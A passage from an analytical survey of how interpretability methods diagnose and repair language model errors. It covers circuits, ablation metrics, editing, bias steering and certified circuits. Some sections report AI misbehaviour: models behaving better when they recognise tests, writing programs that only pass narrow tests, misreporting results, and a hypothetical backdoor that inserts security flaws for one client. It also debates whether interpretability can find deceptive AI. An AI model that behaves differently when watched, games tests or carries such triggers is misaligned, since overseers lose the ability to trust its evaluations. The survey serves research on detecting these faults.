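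The final version of Opus 4.6 no longer mentioned the company in response to the same prompt, but the oracle still did when describing that version's activations. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model still associates the prompt with the experiment. However, Anthropic built the oracle from an early version of Opus 4.6, and an early version was prone to the same mistake. The oracle may have detected the formatting and supplied the name from its own training. An oracle made from a model never trained on the experiment would be a useful control.

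### Monitoring and steering in later models

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored training transcripts for features linked to distress, deception, cheating and other concerns. It flagged a transcript when one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, then used Claude to filter the flagged transcripts before people reviewed the most worrying ones. Besides answer thrashing, the monitoring found programs written to pass a narrow test instead of doing what the task required. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems found this way, but does not say which ones.

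Anthropic also gave an AI agent interpretability tools and asked it to investigate transcripts that already looked suspicious. In one, the model described an image the user had never attached. Its written reasoning did not mention that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, the model abandoned a correct claim after the user objected, and a "not legitimate" feature was active as it did so. Anthropic concludes that the activations indicated the model knew its output was wrong.

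These examples are suggestive, but the agent had instructions to look for conflicts between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. With many features active in a transcript, the agent could easily find one with a fitting label. The examples need a base rate, such as how often the "missing attachment" feature is active when the user has attached an image. Suppressing the feature would not test the diagnosis well, since it seems to represent the fact that the image was missing, which the model failed to act on. A better experiment would be to strengthen the feature and check whether the model then said that the image was missing.

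Another tool translated activations into short descriptions, which a classifier searched for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. About 5% of training episodes contained such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic says it is not yet confident in this method and does not trust it to give precise rates.

Both cards do report interventions on a different problem. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. For Opus 4.6, the researchers measured the difference in activations between paired prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted this difference while the model ran. As a control, they did the same with pairs of sentences that differed in irrelevant ways, such as a train arriving or leaving. Subtracting the test difference moderately increased bad behaviour in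 simulated conversations, while subtracting the control differences had much smaller effects.

The result supports the idea that recognising a test contributes to good behaviour. Anthropic's alternative interpretation is that asking whether a conversation is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, and that it might do the same with real users. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, bad behaviour stayed near zero whatever the researchers suppressed.

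The same experiment on Opus 4.8 gave a less clear result. Suppressing any of three directions related to testing increased bad behaviour, but it also reduced the quality of the model's output. The control directions changed behaviour in the same way, though less strongly, and one reduced the model's comments about being tested about as much as the testing directions did. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore have come from damage to the model.

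### Models that break down when repeating a word

When asked to repeat one word many times, some language models eventually drift into unrelated text. Earlier researchers found that this text could include passages memorised from the training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the fault to a mechanism that normally helps models write fluently.

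Many models give the first token in a text far more attention than its meaning warrants, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. The sink seems to be a harmless place for attention heads to direct surplus attention. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the opening token. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this mark by adding a very large vector to the running state, and later layers attend strongly to that position.

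Repetition confuses the first step. An attention head's output is a weighted average

output = Σ α_j v_j

where v_j is the vector that the head reads from token j, and the weights α_j add up to 1. In the first layer, v_j depends on which token it is but not on its position. If all the tokens are the same, their average is the same as for a single token, however many copies there are. If other words come before the repeated one, their share of the weight shrinks towards zero as the copies accumulate. The model therefore treats later copies like the opening token, and they become attention sinks too.

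To test this, the team set the suspected neurons to zero in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and in Mistral 7B. This shrank the unusually large vectors at both the first token and the repeated tokens. The result is good evidence that the same neurons produce the large vectors in both places, but it doesn't by itself show that removing those neurons restores correct repetition.

Their repair is more targeted than ablation. It records the neuron's activation at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and uses that value at every later position, so the first token keeps its sink. The team shows a few sample outputs as evidence that this stops the breakdown, but reports no success rate over a large set of words. They tested more thoroughly for damage, using five standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, with averages calculated from the five changes.

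| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| Average | −0.29 | +0.22 | −0.68 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for the two Llama models. But Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, which is weak evidence of a small loss. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, this would happen by chance once in 32 times for a given model, or about 9% of the time for at least one of three. A more relevant check would use text with legitimate repetition, such as tables full of zeros, because the repair changes how the model processes this kind of input.

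The explanation is incomplete. Some words don't create attention sinks in Llama 2 however often they recur, and the way the first layer marks the opening token is specific to that model. The team also couldn't explain how attention sinks lead to the release of training data. Their main example of such a release, from the open model Pythia-12B, only paraphrases a web page about 3D printing, and a model could write similar sentences without memorising that page.

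Even so, the team used the partial diagnosis to find other inputs that activate the same neurons without exact repetition. A simple filter for repeated words would miss these inputs.

### Evidence from developers about their own models

The word-repetition study is easier to check than the Claude cases because the models are open and the team published its code. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat its interventions. They can test some predictions about behaviour, but only on publicly available versions.

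Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. An outside researcher who saw Opus 4.6 alternate between 24 and 48 could not have known that the training label was wrong. Developers can compare versions of a model from different stages of training and, at some expense, retrain it without the suspected cause. They are in the best position to confirm a diagnosis, so it is disappointing that the system cards so rarely report a decisive test.

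Selection is harder to correct for. Anthropic doesn't report in the cards how many faults it investigated, how many it failed to explain, or how it chose the examples, so a reader can't tell whether the tool-result case was one success in two attempts or one in fifty. Anthropic also has an interest in some of the conclusions, such as the finding that its model misreported a result without intending to deceive. However, it also published the deception features that complicate that finding, and it admits that the steering damaged Opus 4.8.

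Outside testers have so far learned more about models' behaviour than about its causes. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, and its results support Anthropic's claim that refusals fell but not Anthropic's explanation of the refusals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of misalignment, also had early access. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further work, so it gave no formal assessment.

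Developers could make their reports much more informative without releasing a model. They could list the faults before investigating any of them, then publish the result for each one, including those they could not explain. They could also let outside researchers choose some of the faults and run the interventions on the developer's computers.

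## What happens to a circuit explanation when the inputs change

Researchers tested nearly all of these diagnoses on the same kind of input they had used to make them. Zhao and colleagues' error classifier lost most of its advantage when they applied it to other kinds of problems. Circuits might generalize better than that classifier did. The most detailed evidence comes from a circuit in a small, old model. Later researchers have tested that circuit on altered prompts and with altered methods.

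### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small is an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how it does this. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

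The team found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they describe as carrying out three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the name they still attend to.

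To test the circuit, the team replaced the activity of all other heads with averages from sentences that have the same grammar but mention three different people, so no name is repeated. The circuit alone gave the right name a lead of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's lead. The 87% is a plain ratio, without the correction for a fully ablated model that some other studies make.

The team knew that their explanation had gaps even on these prompts. When they removed all the main name-mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added the backups to the circuit, then looked for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Random sets revealed little difference, but a targeted search found sets whose removal made the two leads differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

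### Sentences that repeat both names

The three steps imply that the model should have trouble when both names appear twice, because removing the repeated names leaves none. To look for such errors, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had enjoyed her day, before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

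This is a success for a partial explanation, since it led the researchers to a weakness that ordinary prompts had not revealed. They concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. The prediction was also only partly right. A model that followed only the three steps would have to guess between the names, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right one more than three-quarters of the time.

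In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They ran the full model and the original circuit on three kinds of prompts, 200 of each, and measured the lead of the correct name, Mary.

| Names in the prompt | Lead in the full model | Lead in the circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
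| John twice, Mary once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model's lead shrank, as expected, but the isolated circuit's lead stayed high. Anyone who relied on the circuit alone would therefore have predicted almost no errors on the prompts where the model is prone to them.

The cause was the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the duplicate-token heads to the inhibition heads. On the new prompts, the second "Mary" also activates this mechanism in the full model, but the test replaces that path's activations with an average. The circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it always suppresses "John", the wrong answer. The team call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.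 One inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but favours "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit.

To find out how the full model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from the second "Mary". This added 10 connections to the original 110 and lowered the circuit's lead to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three mentions of Mary, they added 20 connections and got a lead of 0.974, or 79% of the model's. Repeating the original search for important heads on the new prompts found the same ones, so all 26 heads remained in both circuits.

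They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads did generalise, but the three-step description and the original list of connections failed. The connections missing from that list matter most for diagnosing errors, because the model suppresses the right name through them. The reuse of heads is also less impressive than it sounds, because the new prompts differ from the old ones only by a short sentence or two.

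On the altered prompts, the model also did better when Mary's name came before John's, and one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. The three steps leave out this effect of name order. The errors therefore seem to come from a competition between two suppression signals, in which the order of the names affects the outcome.

Blocking the signal from the second "Mary" should correct many of these errors, since the isolated circuit already does something similar. But a researcher has to know that Mary is the right answer to choose which signal to block. A general repair would have to work out which name to suppress, which is the step the model gets wrong.

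The two teams' accuracy figures are easy to misread. Nainani's team say that the model chooses the right name about 89% of the time when both names appear twice, compared with about 77% in the earlier experiment. However, 89% is simply what their average lead implies for the relative probability of the two names:

1 / (1 + e^(−2.118)) ≈ 0.89

It is probably not a count of correct prompts. The prompts also differed, since the average lead in the earlier experiment was only 1.23.

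### Faithfulness scores under different ablations

A circuit's score can change a lot even when the prompts stay the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit in several ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The original score of 87% came from replacing the output of whole heads. But the circuit's discoverers had described it as heads with particular connections between them, so Miller et al. replaced only the connections outside the circuit, and the median score rose to well over 100%.

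Both scores are valid. They differ because replacing a head's output affects every later part of the model that takes it as input, while replacing a connection affects only one of those parts. The team recommends testing connections when the explanation specifies them, so the more surprising result came from the better test. A circuit that scores well over 100% must be missing parts that push the model away from the right answer.

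The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose the right name leads by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another in the full model, and by 3.0 and 1.0 in the circuit. Dividing the average leads gives

(3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 0.5) ≈ 89%

but dividing first and then averaging gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 ≈ 138%

Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The scores get this large when the full model's lead is close to zero, because that lead is the score's denominator.

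A ratio of leads is hardest to interpret on the prompts that matter most for diagnosing errors, because the right answer's lead is negative or close to zero when the model is wrong or nearly wrong. A circuit can match the model well on average and still explain little about a particular mistake. Researchers who study errors should report the circuit's lead and the model's lead separately for each failing prompt.

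The replacement activations can also supply an answer themselves. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller's team replaced the activations in the rest of the model with those from a prompt about a player of another sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the replacements supplied the other sport. This result doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who wanted only to locate where the model recalls the fact. With the repeated names, by contrast, the ablation helped the circuit find the right answer.

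The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with zeros removes all the information they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so a circuit found this way explains only the choice between the names.

Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer built to run a known program. One of its connections carried only the positions of the tokens. The connection was necessary under zero ablation, but not when its activations were replaced with activations from other prompts, because the positions were the same in every prompt. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the team defined that circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search.

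### Where a fact is located and where an edit works

Testing a diagnosis by repair seems to avoid these difficulties, because if changing the suspected part corrects the output, the diagnosis looks right whatever its faithfulness score. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

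They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

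An effect of 1 means that restoring those layers fully recovered the answer. The team then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact is stored where its tracing effect is largest, editing that layer should work best.

Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

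Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for the tracing effect to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer.

The finding also holds for methods other than ROME. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing facts and strengthening them. On average, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation, which left more for the tracing effect to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

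The team suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has accumulated in others. A successful edit may therefore show only that the chosen layer can affect the answer, which is true of nearly all of them. How much a repair supports a diagnosis depends on how often the same repair would work in the wrong place:

odds after the repair = odds before × P(repair works, right place) / P(repair works, wrong place)

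If we treat ROME's average scores as success rates, the last factor is about 0.99 / 0.96 = 1.03, so a successful repair is almost no evidence that the location is correct. If the same edit worked only 10% of the time elsewhere, the factor would be 9.9. Attempts to repair the model in other places are therefore as informative as the successful repair.

This weakens the earlier diagnoses that rest on amplifying or steering more than those that rest on zeroing a part, because zeroing adds no new signal that could outweigh the error. Hase's team claim that causal tracing is a way to answer a different question from the one someone editing a model needs to ask, but they don't claim that it is wrong about where the information is.

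### The source of acronym errors

A partial circuit can narrow the search for an error's cause, even on inputs unlike those used to find it. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", GPT-2 small should continue with "O". García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo identified a circuit for this task in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), then used it in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* to study the model's mistakes on the third letter.

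Researchers replaced the activations of each of the model's 144 attention heads with those from a prompt with a different third word, and found that three heads mattered most. They then generated 1,000 prompts that the model got wrong. They started from ordinary prompts and changed the third word step by step, following the gradient of a function that is higher when the model answers wrongly. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among the failing prompts as in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times as common.

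Researchers found these failures by searching with the gradient of the whole model rather than the circuit, and the search would have worked just as well if nobody had known about the three heads. The prompts with repeated names are a better example of researchers using a circuit to find model errors.

The circuit helped explain the errors after they occurred. On the failing prompts, all three heads lowered the right letter's score relative to its strongest rival, and head 10 in layer 10 had a much larger effect than the other two. It promoted Q when the answer was A or S. The team had found this head on correct prompts, and it was also a major source of errors, which is encouraging for partial explanations.

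The diagnosis needs two more tests. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured what the head wrote to the output but did not try to repair the errors by changing it. Removing the whole head would be a poor repair because the model also relies on it for correct answers, so suppressing only its contribution to Q would be more precise. The second test is to check whether the head also promotes Q in acronyms ending in A that the model completes correctly. If it does, the errors may depend on whether other heads are strong enough to outweigh it.

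The evidence that A and S are the weak letters could also be stronger. A gradient search may reach some words more easily than others, so each letter's share of the results is not its error rate. The team chose this search because trying every combination of words quickly becomes impractical. But they varied only one word, drawn from a list of single-token nouns, so they could have tested every noun on a sample of prompts and counted the errors for each letter.

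### An edit against hiring bias

The best result on new inputs comes from an intervention that doesn't use a circuit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. They gave the models applications that were identical except for names or other details suggesting the candidate's race or gender, and compared interview rates.

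Instructions not to discriminate worked well on simple prompts, where the bias of four open models stayed below 2 percentage points. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed differences of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

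Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 applications, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

The internal edit starts from the average activations for two groups, such as prompts about Black and White candidates. The difference between these averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u for each layer. The edit then moves every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

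v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose activations along the race direction average 3 for one group and 1 for the other. The edit sets every activation to the midpoint, 2, along that direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

With the edit, the bias of the four open models was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios and many of the tests used real CVs. The edit also worked on bias that removing names from applications would not have prevented, where the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a university such as Howard, which is historically Black, or Georgetown, which is mostly White.

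The cost varied between models. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A cruder edit that zeroed the activations along these directions left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias, so it didn't achieve fairness by making the models accept or reject everyone.

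The edit probably transfers well because it assumes only that a model represents race in roughly the same direction across many prompts and that the biased decisions depend on this representation. It doesn't require an account of how the model gets from race to a decision, which could change with the company or the wording. Even these assumptions can fail, however. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models, which removed only about half of the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

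The models also had anti-bias instructions when the team applied the edit, so the comparison with prompting is between instructions alone and instructions plus the edit. The experiment covers only two racial groups and two genders, and it leaves out parts of real hiring such as detailed job descriptions.

The university result again raises the problem of inferring a cause from a repair. A university may signal prestige or region as well as race, and the team's best evidence that race caused the difference is that the edit reduced it. This evidence is reasonable because the directions came from unrelated scenarios, but a direction that separates the two groups might also encode other things the model associates with them.

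### What the guarantees cover

A model may behave differently on the next prompt, no matter how many prompts researchers have already tested. Two papers from 2026 offer proofs instead of relying on samples, and each covers a different kind of change.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses changes to the dataset that researchers use to find a circuit. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs a procedure many times on randomly altered inputs and takes the most common result. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original input can't change that result. The paper uses this method to decide whether to include each part of a model in the circuit.

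A simplified example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose that each run ignores a random 90% of the prompts, and that a certain head makes it into the circuit in 95% of runs. If someone replaces k of the prompts, only the runs that use at least one of the replaced prompts can change. The head's share of the runs is therefore at least

0.95 − (1 − 0.9^k)

This is 54% for five replaced prompts and 48% for six, so the head keeps its majority if up to five prompts change, whatever the new prompts contain. Researchers can only estimate the 95% from a finite number of runs, so this guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

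Smoothing uses only the results of the search, so it doesn't require a proof about the network's internal arithmetic, but researchers have to repeat the search many times. The certificate covers only the choice of parts, so it would still hold even if the search method reliably chose the same wrong heads.

Hadad and colleagues prove something about the circuit's output instead. Besides their guarantee for small changes to an image, they define one for changes to the ablation. A circuit is patching-robust if

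‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for all α reachable from Z

Here x is a fixed input, f_G is the full network, and f_C is the circuit with the parts of the network outside it set to the values α. The condition must hold for every combination of values those outside parts can take as the input varies over the region Z. This removes one of the choices that made the indirect-object scores so unstable, because the result no longer depends on a particular average or borrowed prompt.

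The number of checks needed depends on how small the circuit has to be. The simplest search removes one part at a time and runs the verification program after each removal, which takes about n checks for a network with n parts. Repeating this until no single part can be removed takes up to about n² checks. A faster search takes about log n checks but gives a weaker guarantee that the circuit is small. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so if a verifier could handle it, the simplest search would take about 144 checks and the repeated search up to about 20,000.

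Even a guarantee over all possible inputs need not identify a unique mechanism. Hadad's team illustrate their definitions with a toy network that has two binary inputs and six parts, whose outputs it combines by exclusive or (written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1). One part outputs x₂, which is also the output of the whole network. Two other parts output x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, and together they give the same result:

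x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

The single part and the pair are both perfectly faithful circuits, and each needs all of its parts, yet they share none. A proof that either one matches the network would be correct, but it would not show which one a researcher should call the explanation.

A more immediate limit for language models is the narrow range of input changes that the guarantees cover. Hadad and colleagues' regions contain only images that differ slightly from chosen ones. For a sentence, the nearest equivalent is a small change to the vectors that represent its words, and most such changes don't correspond to any real word. Adding "Mary was happy" to a prompt makes it longer, so the new prompt lies outside any such region around the original. Adding the sentence to every prompt would also exceed what *Certified Circuits* covers, because its guarantee allows only a limited number of changes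 to the dataset.

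## Whether a useful diagnosis needs a robustness guarantee

None of the diagnoses of language model errors, including those of the 9.11 comparison and the paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy, came with a robustness guarantee, and existing certified methods couldn't have supplied one. Some researchers think this hardly matters, because an engineer can test a repair without knowing whether the explanation behind it holds everywhere. Others hope to use explanations to show that a model has no dangerous faults, which is much harder to establish than the success of one repair.

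### Repairing a known error

Debugging doesn't need a robustness guarantee because the engineer checks each step separately. The engineer uses a partial explanation to decide which part of the model to suspect, changes that part on the failing prompt to test the suspicion, and then runs ordinary tests on other prompts to see whether the repair works more widely. If the explanation is wrong, the repair will often fail, and the engineer will have lost only some time.

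Suppose an online shop uses a language model to compare the weights of products, and it gets 5% of 2,000 comparisons a day wrong. An engineer suspects that the errors come from neurons that represent decimals as Bible verses, so she sets those neurons to zero. She then tests the model on 300 fresh comparisons, picked at random from the shop's records, and finds no errors. At the old error rate, she would have expected 15, and the chance of seeing none was about one in five million. The repair has clearly helped, even if the neurons have nothing to do with the Bible. Each remaining error does little harm, and the shop can check a sample every week. A partial explanation is enough here, provided she also checks that the model still answers other questions properly.

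Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because models compensate for removed parts and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. The team now judges its work by success on practical tasks.

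The team's leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little of how the model recognised a test, but they had shown that the 0% score was misleading.

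### What a clean set of tests shows

The shop's engineer can say more than that the repair helped. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Sandoval's confidence interval uses the same calculation, but for the success rate instead of the failure rate.

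| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For the shop, a bound of 1% means no more than about 20 errors a day. A single failure among the 300 tests would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineer then adjusted the repair, she would need new questions to test it, because she would have fitted it to the old ones and passing the same 300 tests would no longer justify the 1% bound.

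The bound also applies only to inputs that come from the same source as the tests. Suppose that 10% of customers' questions are of a kind missing from the shop's records, perhaps because it has just started selling in another country. The tests provide no information about those questions, so the model could fail on all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 11%

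More tests on the old questions can reduce only the first term. Even with an unlimited number, the bound would stay at 10%.

An engineer can sometimes test every possible input. The bracket experiment by Rai and colleagues used three-digit numbers at four depths, which allows only 3,600 different prompts if the wording stays the same. Running all of them would establish whether the repair works on that template, without statistics or a circuit explanation. Such a test can provide a kind of guarantee, but here it would cover only a task that doesn't require a language model.

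### Faults that tests miss

Suppose a bank uses a model to write software, and the developer discovers that the model adds a security flaw whenever a request mentions a certain client. Researchers trace this to a feature for the client's name and set that feature to zero. The model then adds no flaw in 300 varied requests that mention the client, so the failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. But the bank also wants to know whether anything else could make the model add a flaw.

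The researchers can't answer that from the partial explanation. Suppose another phrase has the same effect and appears in one request in a million. The chance that 300 ordinary requests include it is 0.03%, and the bank would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. An attacker who knew the phrase could use it every time, so its rarity would offer no protection. Zeroing the first feature wouldn't help if the second phrase works through parts of the model that the researchers left unexplained.

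A fault can also be common in real use and still escape testing. If Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 8% of its test conversations, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would have been about one in 70 billion. When a common fault escapes that many tests, the model is therefore more likely to have recognised the tests and behaved differently in them than to have passed by chance. In that case, the 3/n bound does not apply to its behaviour elsewhere.

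The 8% figure also needs caution, because it describes a model that the researchers had altered. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention stopped the model from recognising tests or caused the bad behaviour as a side effect. In Anthropic's later experiment on Opus 4.8, unrelated control directions also increased bad behaviour, so a side effect is a real possibility.

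A repair that works for the wrong reason can mislead people about which inputs to test next. Hase and colleagues found that editing almost any layer of GPT-J could overwrite a fact, so a successful edit did little to confirm where the fact was stored. Someone who only wants the error fixed might not care, but people also use explanations to choose tests. An engineer who believes she has removed an association with Bible verses will probably test numbers that look like verses. If she has actually made the model favour shorter numbers, she needs to test pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger, and her explanation gives her no reason to try them.

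In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares this kind of repair to fixing broken software by changing plausible-sounding settings until it works. Such a fix is brittle because nobody knows what would make it stop working. Gao proposes instead to understand neural networks completely, which he thinks would also help researchers choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour.

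### Proving that a fault is absent

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable, but he withdrew that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily produce reassuring answers, while faking its internal activity would be much harder. Nanda accepts that outward tests have serious flaws, but he thinks people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard than those tests. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers can't easily tell when they have missed something.

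The difficulty is greatest when researchers want to show that a model doesn't have a problem. Finding a feature linked to deception is evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is weak evidence of safety, and it is unclear whether researchers would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% of it. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, that part might be useful enough on its own. Another reader replied that existing explanations fall far short of this, even for the small parts of models that they describe. Nanda added that a supposedly understood feature can carry extra information in the exact value of its activation, and that many rules that make sense separately may combine in unexpected ways.

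Nanda's conclusion is that developers should combine several imperfect methods. If behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous faults and an internal tool misses half, the two together miss

0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

provided that their mistakes are independent. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a 5% miss rate is 50 times too high for that. If both methods tend to miss the same faults, the improvement is smaller.

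Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that any explanation of a terabyte-sized model short enough for a person to use would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months identifying the parts responsible for one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

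This is a strong argument against using a short explanation to certify a whole model. It is weaker against debugging, where the researcher starts from an unusual case and only has to explain that one. Hendrycks and Hiscott also go too far in calling the returns from interpretability roughly nonexistent. They prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, without tracing circuits. Karvonen and Marks's edit against hiring bias is a good example of that approach succeeding, although the edit has no robustness guarantee either.

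Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the general objection that networks are too complex to understand. Potts argues that they should be easier to study than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic, yet biologists have not given up. This argument is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a complete explanation would be short enough to use.

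Gao's evidence of progress is that his team can now use roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels to explain behaviours about as complex as choosing the indirect object, where the circuit in GPT-2 small needed 26 whole attention heads. The test of faithfulness was also somewhat stricter, because the team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of averages over similar prompts, which are more likely to supply part of the answer. However, the team trained new models to have simple circuits rather than explaining existing ones. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on researchers' strictest measures of understanding.

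A reader of Gao's essay objected that a complete explanation would have to contain all the detail in the model, which no person could hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty, the reader argued, would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. If Gao would accept good but fallible arguments, the reader saw little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one.

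### Proofs that assume the worst

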